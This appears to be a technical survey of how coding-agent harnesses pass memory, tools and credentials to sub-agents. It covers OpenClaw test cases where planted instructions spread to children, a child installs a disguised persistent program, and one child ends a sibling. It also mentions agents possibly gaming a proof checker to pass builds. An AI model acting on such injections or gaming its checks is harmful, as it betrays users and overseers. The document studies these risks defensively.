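Codex is the only one of the six that can copy the parent's conversation into a child during ordinary delegation. *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the newer version of its spawning tool copies the full history by default. Barbaste and colleagues found that a filter first removes intermediate tool calls and reasoning, leaving the instructions, the user's messages and the parent's final answers. If the parent had read a configuration file with a planted instruction, the filter would normally drop the file's text as part of a tool result, but the instruction would still reach the child if the parent had repeated it in a final answer.

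A Hermes child starts a new conversation without the parent's history. It receives the project's standing instruction files and two fields written by the parent, a goal and background information. The parent has to put everything else the child needs into those two fields, and it may copy a planted instruction into them.

The same child inherits the parent's API key and its pool of spare keys. Both agents use these keys to call the language model, so the model provider cannot tell parent from child by key in its records, and nobody can revoke the key for the child alone. Hermes can also run a child under another of the user's profiles, with that profile's credentials and terminal rules. Nous Research advises users to make a profile available only if they would let the parent's agent use its keys.

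Credentials can also reach a child through environment variables, which a program receives when it starts. Developers often store keys in these variables. Shi, who examined how Codex starts a child, reports that one of the settings Codex passes on is the parent's shell environment policy, which determines the variables a command can see. Gemini CLI removes variables whose names look like credentials before it runs a command. A Pi child can read any key file that the user's account can read.

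### Recursion depth

| Agent | Can a child start children? | Children at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Not by default; a setting raises the depth | 6 open threads by default |
| Gemini CLI | No, even if its definition grants all tools | One after another |
| Hermes | Not by default; needs a special role and a higher depth setting | 10 by default, up from 3 in July |
| Mistral Vibe | No, in the July release | 32 by default; one in July |
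| OpenCode | Not by default in July; users could allow it for each agent, with no limit on depth | Several in parallel |
| Pi, with the extension | Yes, with no depth counter | 4, from up to 8 tasks per call |

In Pi, a child that has the extension's tool can use it as its parent did. If every agent used the tool once with the full eight tasks, three generations would contain 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 children. The limit of four tasks at once applies to each call, so it slows this growth but does not stop it.

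### Definitions that a model writes

Barbaste and colleagues identify OpenCode as the only agent in their study that lets a model generate custom agents. The model writes an identifier, a description of when to use the agent, and a system prompt. According to a copy of OpenCode's version 1 guidance on skills.sh, a person starts this process by running `opencode agent create`, choosing where to save the agent and describing it. The model writes most of the definition, but the person can read it before any task begins, so the agent counts as registered in advance. The version 2 manual covers only agents that users define in files or configuration entries.

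Mistral Vibe has since added sub-agents defined at run time. If there is no custom sub-agent, the parent can start a generic one that has the parent's tools and follows instructions the parent writes for the task. Hermes works this way by default, since its harness builds each child's system prompt from the parent's goal and background information.

Codex combines a stored role with a task message. It also has an experimental tool that starts one child for each row of a spreadsheet, using an instruction template with placeholders for the columns. If the rows listed configuration files, the tool would work much like the `audit-settings` workflow in Claude Code and carry the same risk from planted file names.

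Codex makes it harder for a model to register an agent on its own. It keeps project agents in the `.codex` folder, which the sandbox makes read-only even when the rest of the project is writable. Claude Code, by contrast, can load an agent file that Claude wrote seconds earlier.

In Mistral Vibe, Hermes and the inline agents in Claude Managed Agents, the parent's model can write a child's instructions but cannot narrow its tools. All three companies seem unwilling to let a model set permissions, which is understandable after cases like the OpenSage sub-agent that received a debugger it did not need. But it means that a generated file-auditor gets a shell whenever its parent has one. If the child instead received the intersection of the parent's tools and the tools the model requested, the model could reduce the child's access but not expand it. If the model chose badly, the child might fail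 at its task or keep a tool it didn't need, but it would have no more access than it gets now.

### The file-auditor under four rules

Take the usual parent, with `read`, `write`, `shell` and `web`. The machine also has a `deploy` tool, which publishes configuration files to live servers, and the parent does not have it. Let P be the parent's tools, D the tools that the child's definition grants, and N the tools that the parent's rules explicitly deny. The four rules are then:

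```
full copy:            child = P
intersection:         child = P ∩ D
deny rules only:      child = D \ N    (D without the tools in N)
definition decides:   child = D
```

A careful author gives the file-auditor only `read`, but leaving out the tool list grants it every tool on the machine in this example. The result also depends on whether the parent lacks `deploy` because a rule denies it or because nobody granted it.

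| Rule | Definition lists only `read` | No list; a rule denies the parent `deploy` | No list; nobody granted the parent `deploy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | read, write, shell, web | read, write, shell, web | read, write, shell, web |
| Intersection | read | read, write, shell, web | read, write, shell, web |
| Deny rules only | read | read, write, shell, web | read, write, shell, web, deploy |
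| Definition decides | read | read, write, shell, web, deploy | read, write, shell, web, deploy |

Full copy gives the careful author's file-auditor three tools that its author did not intend it to have. Letting the definition decide gives that file-auditor only the intended tools, but it also lets the careless author's file-auditor publish to live servers, which its parent cannot do. The intersection never gives the child more than any other rule does, but it cannot narrow the child's tools if the definition doesn't list any, so the careless author's file-auditor still gets a shell.

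Passing on only deny rules works as well as an intersection as long as the parent's denials cover everything it lacks. This holds where agents may do anything that no rule forbids, because they then lack a tool only if a rule denies it. OpenCode's defaults in July were close to this inside the project folder. Passing on only deny rules fails when a parent lacks a tool because nobody granted it. For example, someone might connect a new tool server and grant it to a deployment agent without denying it to the others. A child with no tool list could then use the server even though its parent could not.

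An "ask" rule can disappear in the same way, because it is not a denial. If the parent has to ask before running shell commands and the child's definition allows them, the child can run them without asking. Denying `web` achieves little if the child keeps the shell.

### Tight and loose coupling

With tight coupling, the user sets one policy for a session, and it also applies to any child the session starts. If the session has no network access, neither do its children, including any whose instructions nobody has read. In Hermes, a stop command also applies to the session's background children and their descendants, and each returns what it has finished so far.

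A child can also inherit excess permissions or other settings that suited the parent's work but are wrong for its own. A user may choose `--yolo` for one tedious step, and a reviewed file-auditor started later in that session then runs without its sandbox. Vaughan describes a less dangerous case in Codex, where the spawning tool doesn't show the parent a way to choose a cheaper model, so the children run on the parent's expensive model even for simple jobs.

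Reviewing an agent's definition is more useful when the agent's permissions depend less on its parent's. In OpenCode version 2, a reviewer whose file denies editing and shell commands keeps those limits however permissive its parent is, so someone who approved the file knows what the agent can do in any session. A restricted parent can also call a specialist that has a permission the parent lacks. With `pr-creator`, for example, the main agent can read untrusted web pages without having permission to push code itself. But the parent still writes the specialist's task, so a prompt injection could make the parent tell the specialist to push the wrong branch, which is the confused deputy problem again. Delegating this way is safest when the specialist can do very little with its extra permission.

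An unreviewed definition provides no such assurance, so a generated child should at least stay within its parent's permissions. Mistral's rule for custom sub-agents seems the best of these designs, because the session sets the upper limit and the agent's file can only lower it. A tool that the file forbids stays off even when the user has switched off every approval prompt. The drawback is that a restricted parent cannot call a specialist like `pr-creator`. Mistral's generic child has no such file, so only its parent's instructions narrow its work.

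## OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero: tests of inherited memory and tools

A permission ceiling limits what a child agent may do, but it does not block a prompt injection in the memory the child inherits. Cai and colleagues studied this problem in three open-source systems in May 2026. They ran their main tests on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines and message through chat apps, then compared it with Hermes and with Agent Zero, a general-purpose agent framework.

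The tests assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent, for example by sending a message to an assistant that reads email or manages a group chat. They check whether the harness keeps the damage from reaching other agents.

### A model of parents and children

The model arranges agents in a tree. The main agent, a₀, is the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, such as planning or retrieval, which determines the tools and services it may use. Each agent also has capabilities, separate from its role, for starting and ending child agents, giving them work, exchanging messages and talking to the user.

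| Symbol | Meaning | Example: the file-auditor |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) ∈ E | a is the parent of b | The main agent started the file-auditor |
| ρ(b) | b's role | Reader |
| τ(ρ(b)) | The tools that this role allows | {read} |
| κ(b) | b's capabilities | {communicate} |
| μ(b) | How much of the parent's memory b should inherit: all, a selected part or none | A selected part |
| m(b) | The memory b can actually access | The task and the folder's name |

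The model also distinguishes session-based agents, which keep a conversation open over many turns, from task-oriented agents, which start from a prompt for one job and return a result.

A secure system has to preserve three rules, or invariants. In slightly simplified notation, where σ(a, b) is the part of its memory that parent a selects for child b, they are:

```
termination:  a may end b only if kill ∈ κ(a)
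              and (a is b's parent or a = a₀)

memory:       m(b) ⊆ m(a)       if b should inherit everything
              m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b)    if b should inherit a selected part
              m(b) = ∅          if b should inherit nothing

resources:    Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))
```

The resource rule expresses least privilege rather than attenuation, because it does not refer to the parent's tools. The memory rule depends on what someone intended the child to inherit. If the intended mode is "everything", a planted instruction can pass from parent to child without breaking any rule.

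### Copied memory and the joke-teller

The first failure occurs when the harness copies the parent's whole memory into the child, so that m(b) = m(a), although the child needs only a small part of it. Suppose a planted line, ε, gets into the main agent's memory. The main agent then starts three children, and each of them starts three more. Every copy includes ε:

ε ∈ m(a₀) → ε ∈ m(child) → ε ∈ m(grandchild)

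The attacker planted the line once, and all twelve descendants now have it. A child started before the line arrived would not have it, because its copy predates the injection. OpenClaw's default settings in March 2026 allowed only one generation of children, so a user would have had to raise the limit for the twelve-agent case to occur.

A narrow starting prompt can stop the spread. If a task-oriented file-auditor receives only "list the outdated settings in config/", it starts without ε and has none to pass on to its own children. Cai and colleagues call this a partial barrier. The parent writes the prompt, so a parent already following ε may include it. The file-auditor may also open the file that contains the planted line.

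The clearest experiment tests whether a child follows a rule that a user set only for its parent. The researchers told the main agent to read a text file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", and checked that this worked. The main agent then started a child named `history-jokester` to tell jokes about history, and nobody mentioned the rule or the file to it. The researchers changed the file's text and sent the child a message containing "popcorn". The child read the file and reported the new text.

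Changing the file was a useful control because it showed that the child wasn't repeating an answer from its parent's history. Cai and colleagues also conclude that the inheritance is "live", but this doesn't follow, because a child with an old copy of the rule would also open the file and find the new text.

The researchers do not establish how the rule reached the child. OpenSkyNet's *Sub-Agents*, a copy of OpenClaw's manual from about the time of the tests, says that children are isolated by default and that only two instruction files are added to their context. The manual's *Sub-agents* page from May describes an exception for a child with its own chat thread, which starts with a fork of the parent's conversation. Discord was the only chat app in which OpenClaw supported such threads. The researchers worked in Discord with session-based children, so a fork is a likely explanation.

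The dates do not quite fit, however, because the version tested seems to predate forking. The test used "Version 3.13", presumably 2026.3.13, which came out on 14 March according to realvco's *v2026.3.13* (2026), while the website OpenClaw Playbook lists forking as new in version 2026.4.23. Thread sessions may already have copied the conversation before the manual described it, or the rule may have reached the child in a file. OpenClaw's model chooses whether to leave information in the chat history or save it to a database or a memory file. In late May, OpenClaw announced a change that keeps memory files out of a child's starting context by default. If the rule did reach the child in a file, turning off forks would not prevent the problem.

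If OpenClaw forked the conversation by design, the joke-teller inherited what the default setting gave it, and the memory invariant held. The fault would then be the default itself, which few users would expect. A person who asks for a joke-teller has no reason to think it will follow old instructions about a file.

### Tools that do not depend on the role

By default, an OpenClaw child in March had every tool except a few for managing sessions and the system. The joke-teller could therefore use files, the web, any installed plugins and, once the researchers had enabled it, the shell. In the security test, the researchers gave a child a starting task unrelated to running programs, then told it to run a disguised program and set that program to start again at login. The child did both, and OpenClaw neither blocked it nor asked for approval.

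The researchers kept most of the default settings, but they turned on command-line access and gave the child its instructions directly. The test therefore shows what the harness permits, but not how easily a stranger could persuade the child to do it. The child had no tool that its parent lacked, which satisfies attenuation, but it had more access than its task needed, which violates least privilege.

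In OpenClaw, an operator could set a list of allowed or denied tools for sub-agents, but the same list applied to both the joke-teller and the programmer. For finer control, the operator had to register another agent. A child run under that agent's name followed that agent's tool policy, while any other child followed its parent's.

By May, an operator could also turn on `requireAgentId`, so that the harness starts a child only if the parent names a configured agent. Together with a list of permitted names, this setting comes close to the model's mapping from roles to tools, with each configured agent serving as a role. The setting is off by default, and the parent still writes the task. A child can still use the main agent's logins if its own agent has none, and OpenClaw did not yet support fully separate credentials.

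### Memory that goes out of date

An OpenClaw parent does not wait for its child to finish, and the two do not keep their memories in step. If the parent starts the file-auditor at 10:00 and the user corrects an instruction at 10:05, the auditor continues with the instruction from 10:00:

m(b) = m(a) at 10:00 ≠ m(a) at 10:05

Because of the same gap, deleting a planted line from the parent's memory does not remove it from children that started earlier. Giving children less memory reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, since even a short prompt can go out of date. What a task-oriented child learns during its job also stays with that child unless it reports it to the parent.

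For the demonstration, the researchers created a shared file containing the word SAFE. The main agent read the shared file and recorded in a second file that it had verified it. Meanwhile, a child agent overwrote the shared file with COMPROMISED. The record of the successful check remained, and neither agent received notice of the other's actions.

This hazard is real but is weak evidence for the claim about inherited memory, because any two programs that share a file can face it, whether or not one started the other and whatever memory they have. A closer test would have removed a planted instruction from the parent and then checked whether an existing child still obeyed it. Cai and colleagues derive that case from the model but do not report trying it.

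### A child that ended its sibling

The fourth failure was one of control, in which one child agent terminated another. The main agent started two children, a reporter that gave the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes and a tracker that updated the price every ten seconds for an hour. The researchers then told the reporter, in its own session, to terminate the tracker, and it did so halfway through the tracker's task. The reporter was neither the tracker's parent nor the main agent, so this broke the termination rule. An attacker could use the same weakness to remove a child that monitors or checks the others, although the owner would probably notice an agent disappearing.

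OpenClaw's developers had apparently fixed this problem just before the tested release. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a child in version 2026.3.8 or earlier could end or redirect a sibling, even from inside a sandbox. The redirected sibling would act with its own tools, which might be broader than the child's. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.3.11 removed the control tool from children that cannot have children of their own, and rejected requests aimed at anything outside the caller's descendants.

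Cai and colleagues do not mention this fix or identify the tool that the reporter used. They attribute the termination to the agent's "own reasoning process", but a model has to call a tool or run a command to end another agent. The reporter may have used the shell, which a fix to the control tool would not cover. The fix may also have been incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026), an advisory from 26 March, describes a related gap that still let children send messages to sessions their restrictions should have blocked. Without the command log, nobody can tell whether the experiment found a new flaw.

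### Five other models and two other frameworks

To check whether the failures came from one model's behaviour, Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from five other companies: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The failures occurred with all five. They conclude that the weakness is in the harness and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

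The results support the part about the harness, since it copied the memory and supplied the tools, and no model controlled either. The claim about changing models needs more evidence. The study doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rates, for these models or for the original tests, so readers can't tell a model that obeyed once in twenty attempts from one that obeyed every time. Newer models have since replaced all five, and some may refuse more often. Even if they do, the copied instruction would remain in the child's memory.

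Hermes and Agent Zero were less exposed than OpenClaw. Neither had session-based children, so no such child could end a task-oriented sibling. Both gave a child a limited prompt instead of the parent's conversation, but the child could still work from outdated information. Neither system matched tools to roles, but attackers had fewer ways to reach a child, and Hermes asked the user to confirm commands containing certain keywords. Cai and colleagues object that these confirmation requests shift the burden of security to users, who may not understand what they are approving.

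They attribute most of the difference to missing features rather than to a deliberate security design. This seems right for memory and termination. A limited starting prompt is a convention that a developer could drop in the next release, and there was no rule about which agents could terminate others because there was nothing for it to govern. For tools, the description is a little harsh on Hermes, which by July explicitly barred a child from gaining tools its parent lacked. Both systems would need new checks if they added long-lived children that users could talk to directly.

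### A registry that checks every call

For the problems with tools and termination, Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry. When a parent starts child b, it registers the child's capabilities κ(b) and its tools φ(b), with the tools taken from its role:

φ(b) = τ(ρ(b))

Neither set can change afterwards. A gate in the harness intercepts each call, looks up the child's entry and permits the call only if the tool or capability is listed there. If the file-auditor registers as a reader, its entry contains `read`, so the gate denies shell calls regardless of the auditor's instructions. Ending an agent also requires a check of the tree, so the Bitcoin reporter could not end the tracker without approval from their common parent.

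Under the registry's soundness theorem, no child can use a tool outside its role. This follows almost directly from the definition of the gate, and it holds only if every action passes through the gate and is correctly identified there. A child whose role includes the shell could terminate a sibling with an ordinary system command, and the gate would record a permitted use of the shell. The registry therefore works best for roles that do not need the shell.

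For generated agents, the harder problem is where the role comes from. Somebody has to write the mapping τ, which assigns tools to roles that already exist. If a parent agent creates a "configuration-drift analyst" during a task and the mapping has no entry for that role, the harness can refuse to start the agent, start it with no tools, or let a model write the entry, in which case the model that created the agent would also set its limits.

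The parent also registers the child, and the study's threat model assumes that an attacker may already have compromised the parent. A compromised parent could register a file-auditor as an editor to give it write permission. Cai and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring attenuation, but the parent usually has write access and a shell that it could pass on. They also don't say what happens when a role requires a tool that the parent lacks. The harness would have to either remove the tool, which breaks the equation above, or refuse to start the child.

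In a workable version, people would write and review a short list of roles, and models would write the agents that fill them. A parent could then create any number of file-auditors with different instructions, all with the tools of the reader role. Reviewers would read far less than if they had to approve each agent's definition. A separate check would still have to establish whether the reader role was enough for the task, because a compromised parent would choose the most powerful role available.

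### Labelled memory and a revocation log

Cai and colleagues would limit what a child inherits by dividing the parent's memory into segments, each with a label such as public, task-local or privileged. The child would receive only the segments its role is cleared to read. In the joke-teller case, the "popcorn" rule would carry a task-local label from the main agent's session, and the joke-teller would not have high enough clearance to receive it.

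Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate labelling, which they leave for future work. If the parent's model assigns the labels, a planted instruction could be worded to influence its own label. The harness could label text more reliably by its source, treating the user's messages, web pages and file contents differently, but this stops working once the parent writes a summary that mixes them.

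Sensitivity labels are also poorly suited to stopping prompt injection. They are designed to keep secrets from agents that should not see them, but a prompt injection is dangerous because of where it came from. A line planted on a public web page contains nothing confidential, so it would normally be labeled "public", and every child agent could inherit it. Stopping it would require a second label for trustworthiness, which means recording the provenance of each piece of memory as well as of each agent.

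The proposed fix for outdated memory is a shared log that agents can add to but not rewrite. Suppose the file-auditor starts at 10:00 with segment 7, which contains a planted line. At 10:05, the parent discovers the line and adds "revoke segment 7" to the log. At 10:06, before acting on the segment, the auditor checks the log, sees that the segment was revoked after 10:00 and ignores it.

Somebody still has to discover the injection, and a revocation cannot undo what the auditor did before 10:05. It also may not reach conclusions that the auditor has already drawn from segment 7 and stored in its own words. The parent controls the log, so a compromised parent might also revoke a legitimate safety instruction. If the child's model checks the log, it may fail to act on the result. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the harness checks the log before committing any action.

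The formula also needs to count updates as well as revocations if it is to handle Cai and colleagues' own shared-file demonstration. It treats a segment as valid unless the log contains a later revocation. In the demonstration, the log would contain an update but no revocation, so the formula would still accept the old check, even though Cai and colleagues say the update makes it stale.

The paper does not report implementing or measuring any of these defences. For each demonstration, it explains why the relevant defence would have prevented the outcome, but it does not repeat the test with the defence in place. The defences' drawbacks are also unknown, including how often a strict role or label would deprive a child agent of something it needed.

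### OpenClaw's position and later versions

Cai and colleagues informed the maintainers of the affected systems before publication but record no reply. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a manual page from September, explains how the project classifies such findings. The project treats each gateway, the server process that connects agents to their users, as a single zone of trust for one person or a team whose members trust each other. The maintainers close reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, login or sandbox. They would probably not class the joke-teller as a vulnerability, but the earlier sibling flaw qualified because it crossed a sandbox boundary.

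This position is reasonable for a person running one assistant with full knowledge of what it can do. It fits less well when the assistant reads email from strangers, because text from people outside the zone of trust then enters the agent's memory. OpenClaw's own advice is to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage, which is also the study's main argument.

Later releases fixed some of the problems. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* says that a child can now see only the children it controls, and that a child with none of its own cannot cancel another session's work. If a child inherits a conversation, its own task arrives in a marked message at the end, and the manual describes older task messages as background rather than instructions. This may help a model ignore an old "popcorn" rule, but the rule remains in the inherited conversation. Children in chat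 threads still start with a copy of the parent's conversation unless the caller or the operator chooses otherwise.

OpenClaw has also expanded the list of tools it withholds from every sub-agent, and its *Sub-agent tool policy* states that ordinary permission settings cannot restore them. These limits depend on configuration and on a sub-agent's depth in the tree, so a sub-agent that tells jokes and one that writes code at the same depth get the same tools unless an operator configures them separately.

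Restrictions can also fail to pass from parent to child. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.22. When a restricted child started an agent in an external harness such as Claude Code, the new agent did not inherit the limits on depth, number of children or which agents it could control. A harness therefore has to pass on the limits even when it withholds the memory.

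Other changes have increased the exposure. By default, children can now start children of their own down to a depth of five, compared with one generation in March, so a copied instruction could travel further. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 warn operators that agents with session tools can now read and search other agents' conversations unless someone has restricted this. Children above the lowest permitted level have a tool for reading session histories, so outside a sandbox, a file-auditor that starts with an empty conversation can apparently still read its parent's, including the planted line. In the study's model, m(b) covers all the memory an agent can access, including memory it didn't start with, so such a child would break the rule for agents that should inherit nothing. To isolate the auditor, an operator now has to start it without a copy of the conversation and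 also either narrow the visibility setting or run it in a sandbox.

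## L3M: machine-checked limits on child agents

Cai and colleagues proposed a registry of child permissions but reported no tests of it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working runtime, developed at Amazon, that enforces similar limits and comes with computer-checked proofs about them. L3M is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A developer can write a function, state a property of it as a theorem and write a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

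One of L3M's theorems reads:

```
theorem grant_restrict_le (parent role : Grant) :
  (parent.restrict role).le parent = true
```

A grant records what an agent may do, with separate entries for the shell, the network, Git branches, mail, spawning and so on. The function `restrict` cuts a parent's grant down to a role, and `le` compares two grants. The theorem covers every possible parent and role, including cases that someone writing tests might miss. It applies to the function the harness runs, so a later change that broke the property would not compile unless the developer also weakened the theorem.

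When an agent starts, the harness turns each permission in its grant into a token, and every operation on files, processes, the network or Git requires the matching token. The harness shows the model only the tools that its tokens cover. An instruction planted in text the model reads may lead it to try pushing to the main branch, but text cannot create the token that the push requires.

### A spawn, step by step

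Suppose `alice/main`, which has a shell and access to a few websites, asks the harness to start a file-auditor child with neither. The harness looks up the parent's current grant in a ledger that records every agent, its parent and the grants issued, then checks that the request lies within that grant. If the request is wider in any respect, the harness refuses it. The intersection rule used in other coding agents would instead trim the request and start the child with fewer permissions than the parent requested.

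The parent also needs permission to spawn, which has three levels: no children, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or children that persist.

Next, the harness lends the child part of the parent's fuel, a budget counted in model calls. It names the child `alice/main/file-auditor` and keeps the child's branches and directory under the parent's. Because the names are nested, a parent can find and read the logs of all its descendants.

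The file-auditor cannot be strictly read-only, because every L3M agent may write its own files. But it works on its own branch, so its edits don't change the parent's copy, and the harness can undo any edits it makes with the file tools.

Part of the child's definition exists in advance. Its standing instructions come from a persona, which is a set of text files for a role. Only a person can publish a persona, but each agent may edit its own copy. The theorems limit the child's grant regardless of what those files contain.

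### Lending fuel and getting it back

If a parent has 100 units of fuel and spends none itself, its loans work like this:

| Event | Lent to children | Left for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 |
| The first child asks for 60, and the harness agrees | 60 | 40 |
| A second child asks for 50, and the harness refuses | 60 | 40 |
| The parent retires the first child, which has used nothing | 0 | 100 |
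| The second child asks for 50 again, and the harness agrees | 50 | 50 |

The budget theorem covers one batch of loans. The children's limits plus whatever the parent has left can never exceed the parent's original limit:

60 + 40 ≤ 100

The theorem does not cover a whole run. Suppose the first child had used 25 of its 60 units before the parent retired it. Eisenach and colleagues state that a retired child's loan returns to its parent and the harness rebuilds the parent's account from its living children, but they do not specify whether the harness deducts the 25 units. Without that deduction, the parent would have 100 units again instead of 75, and could use far more than 100 in total by repeatedly starting and retiring children. They acknowledge that extending the bound to later loans and returns needs a further proof, so their headline claim that a root's budget limits everything its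 subtree can use is broader than the theorem.

Retiring an agent also deletes its working directory and grant, so nothing can run under its name again, but its log remains. If the agent has children, the harness retires them too, starting with the deepest. This prevents the orphaned sub-agents that Reid and colleagues describe. The harness cannot recall anything an agent has already sent to another machine.

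### The root grant and the agents below it

A person writes the grant at the top of the tree. Agents can issue grants to others within their own limits, but they cannot issue grants to themselves or write a person's grant. The exception is a permission called `wild`, which includes a shell with no sandbox. An agent with that shell could edit the ledger, and only the review of its shell calls could prevent this.

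Eisenach and colleagues prove that once the root has a child, the grants in the tree do not all stay within the root's stored grant. An agent can access its own branches because of its name, so its stored grant does not list them. If `alice/main` lets the file-auditor read one of those branches, the auditor's grant lists a branch that the root's does not, even though the parent shared only access it already had.

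Their corrected theorem adds these permissions back. If d is any agent below the root, and a₁ to aₙ are all the agents above it, including the root, then:

grant(d) ≤ grant(root) + own(a₁) + … + own(aₙ)

Here own(a) means a's own branches and the mail permissions that come with its name. The theorem holds for every ledger that the agents themselves could produce. It does not cover later grants by a person, who can give an agent more than the root has.

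This guarantee is weaker than attenuation at every link of the chain. Suppose the root has web access and starts a middle agent without it, which then starts a file-auditor. The root can later grant web access directly to the auditor, because the harness checks a new grant against the permissions of the agent issuing it, which may be a grandparent. The auditor then has a permission that its parent lacks. This seems reasonable, since an agent that held the permission passed it on, but an administrator who has read only the middle agent's grant can't assume that every agent below it has the same limits.

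### Programs that agents write for themselves

L3M agents can also write their own tools. Instead of reading 40 configuration files one by one, the file-auditor could write a short Lean program that scans them all and returns the suspicious lines, so the model would only have to read the result. The program becomes a tool the next time the agent starts, if it passes three checks:

- It must be a single expression that uses only approved building blocks. The harness checks the expression's form before Lean processes the file, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
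- It must declare which of eleven kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. A program that uses a kind it did not declare fails Lean's type check.
- The agent's existing tokens must cover everything it declares.

The program can start child agents, but only through the same spawn check. It cannot call the model directly or use a shell. Claude Code's orchestration scripts have similar restrictions, but their children usually inherit the session's permission mode. Children of an L3M program have their own grants. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) proposes a related design in which agents write policies for their own harness and a verifier checks each policy before it loads.

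Eisenach and colleagues prove that an accepted program directly names only approved components. They rely on the design and on tests, rather than a proof, for assurance that malicious source code cannot affect the machine while Lean loads it.

Such programs can also limit prompt injection. A program could pass the text of a configuration file to a new child with an empty grant, ask whether any setting is outdated, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear". If the file contains the planted line about deleting the backup folder, the child may obey it, but the parent receives only one of the three words. Each file can pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to the parent, provided timing and failures reveal nothing more. The answer may still be wrong, and the parent doesn't learn which setting is outdated or why, so this suits a first pass better than a full audit.

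### What the proofs rest on

The proofs depend on Lean's kernel being correct. L3M's developers used Lean 4.32.0, and two updates in July 2026 each fixed a kernel bug that could let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026; *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, revealed the second bug. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains that ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026).

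These bugs give little reason to doubt L3M's theorems, since its developers weren't trying to deceive their own proof checker. They would matter more if agents started to improve L3M's source code. Eisenach and colleagues discuss this use and recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification, because an agent rewarded for a successful build might exploit a kernel bug or weaken a theorem. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean can now also recheck a project with several separate kernels, one of which has its own proof of consistency.

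The larger gap is between the individual checks and the whole system, because Eisenach and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that the checks together make the runtime secure. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what the kernel verifies from the assumptions needed to apply a theorem to a deployed agent. L3M narrows the gap between the two because its theorems concern the code that runs, but they still depend on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and a few small C files working correctly. No theorem covers the checker in the build process that prevents code from forging tokens.

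*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime that also enforces attenuation. It completed all 33 of its test tasks, with an unauthorised-effect count of 0 out of 119. These tests provide evidence about how the parts work together, which L3M's theorems do not, but they can't rule out failures on untested inputs.

### Misusing a valid grant

L3M's threat model assumes that a prompt injection succeeds and that the model follows every injected instruction. The grant then limits the damage, but the agent can still misuse any permission in it. A file-auditor allowed to read a folder containing an access key can copy the key into its report. If it is also allowed to push to a shared branch, it can publish the key there.

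The theorems also do not show that a grant was sensible. If a person gives one agent both private source code and access to any website, L3M enforces that choice, and the agent can leak the code. A parent can pass its whole grant to a child, so least privilege still depends on the person or model that writes the request.

Unlike the grants in *DelegateGuard*, L3M's grants have no entry for a task's purpose. Adding a purpose such as "audit configuration files" would not show that the auditing agent's findings are correct or that its parent should act on them.

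### The cost in completed work

Eisenach and colleagues measured how these restrictions affected performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done in a command-line environment. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task and 75 minutes for each. A "tame" tool is one whose effects the harness can undo or a token has limited in advance, which excludes the shell. In the reviewed configurations, a second model assessed each shell call and could debate it with the agent. If they still disagreed, a preset answer replaced the decision a person would normally make.

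| Configuration | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with shell, reviewed, disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| L3M with shell, reviewed, disagreements rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| L3M, tame tools only, no programs of its own | 24.3% | 41.5 |

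Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. The figure is just over half (18 against 34) if successful attempts are counted instead of tasks. The apparent benefit of letting agents write programs is one extra task, ten solved instead of nine, although the system prompt did little to encourage agents to write them.

Even when L3M had a shell, it also solved fewer tasks than Claude Code. Much of the difference may be because its developers had not tuned it, but Claude Code's shell could reach the network and L3M's sandboxed shell could not. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from L3M's restrictions and how much from its immature harness.

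Review nearly doubled the number of model calls and had no clear effect on success. The agent and its reviewer still disagreed on 2.4% of reviewed calls, so a person would have had to decide only those. This is a promising way to save human attention, but the runs included only ordinary work, with no attacks, so they do not show how many harmful calls the reviewer would have caught.

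## Automatic design of agents: performance and safety results

L3M limits what a child agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the child's definition is good. Most research on how well models design agents is about search programs, in which a model proposes many designs and the program tests each one and keeps the best. Only some of these findings apply to an ordinary parent agent, which writes one prompt for one child without searching.

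### The search loop

The field takes its name from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). In its method, Meta Agent Search, a model called the meta agent writes other agents as Python code. It reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, implements it as a single function and reviews its own work twice. The program then runs the function on test questions, giving the meta agent up to five chances to fix errors. In outline:

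```
archive = hand-made designs and their scores
repeat:
    examples = choose designs from the archive
    design   = the meta agent writes a new design, given the examples
    score    = run the design on the test questions
    add the design and its score to the archive
deploy the design with the best score
```

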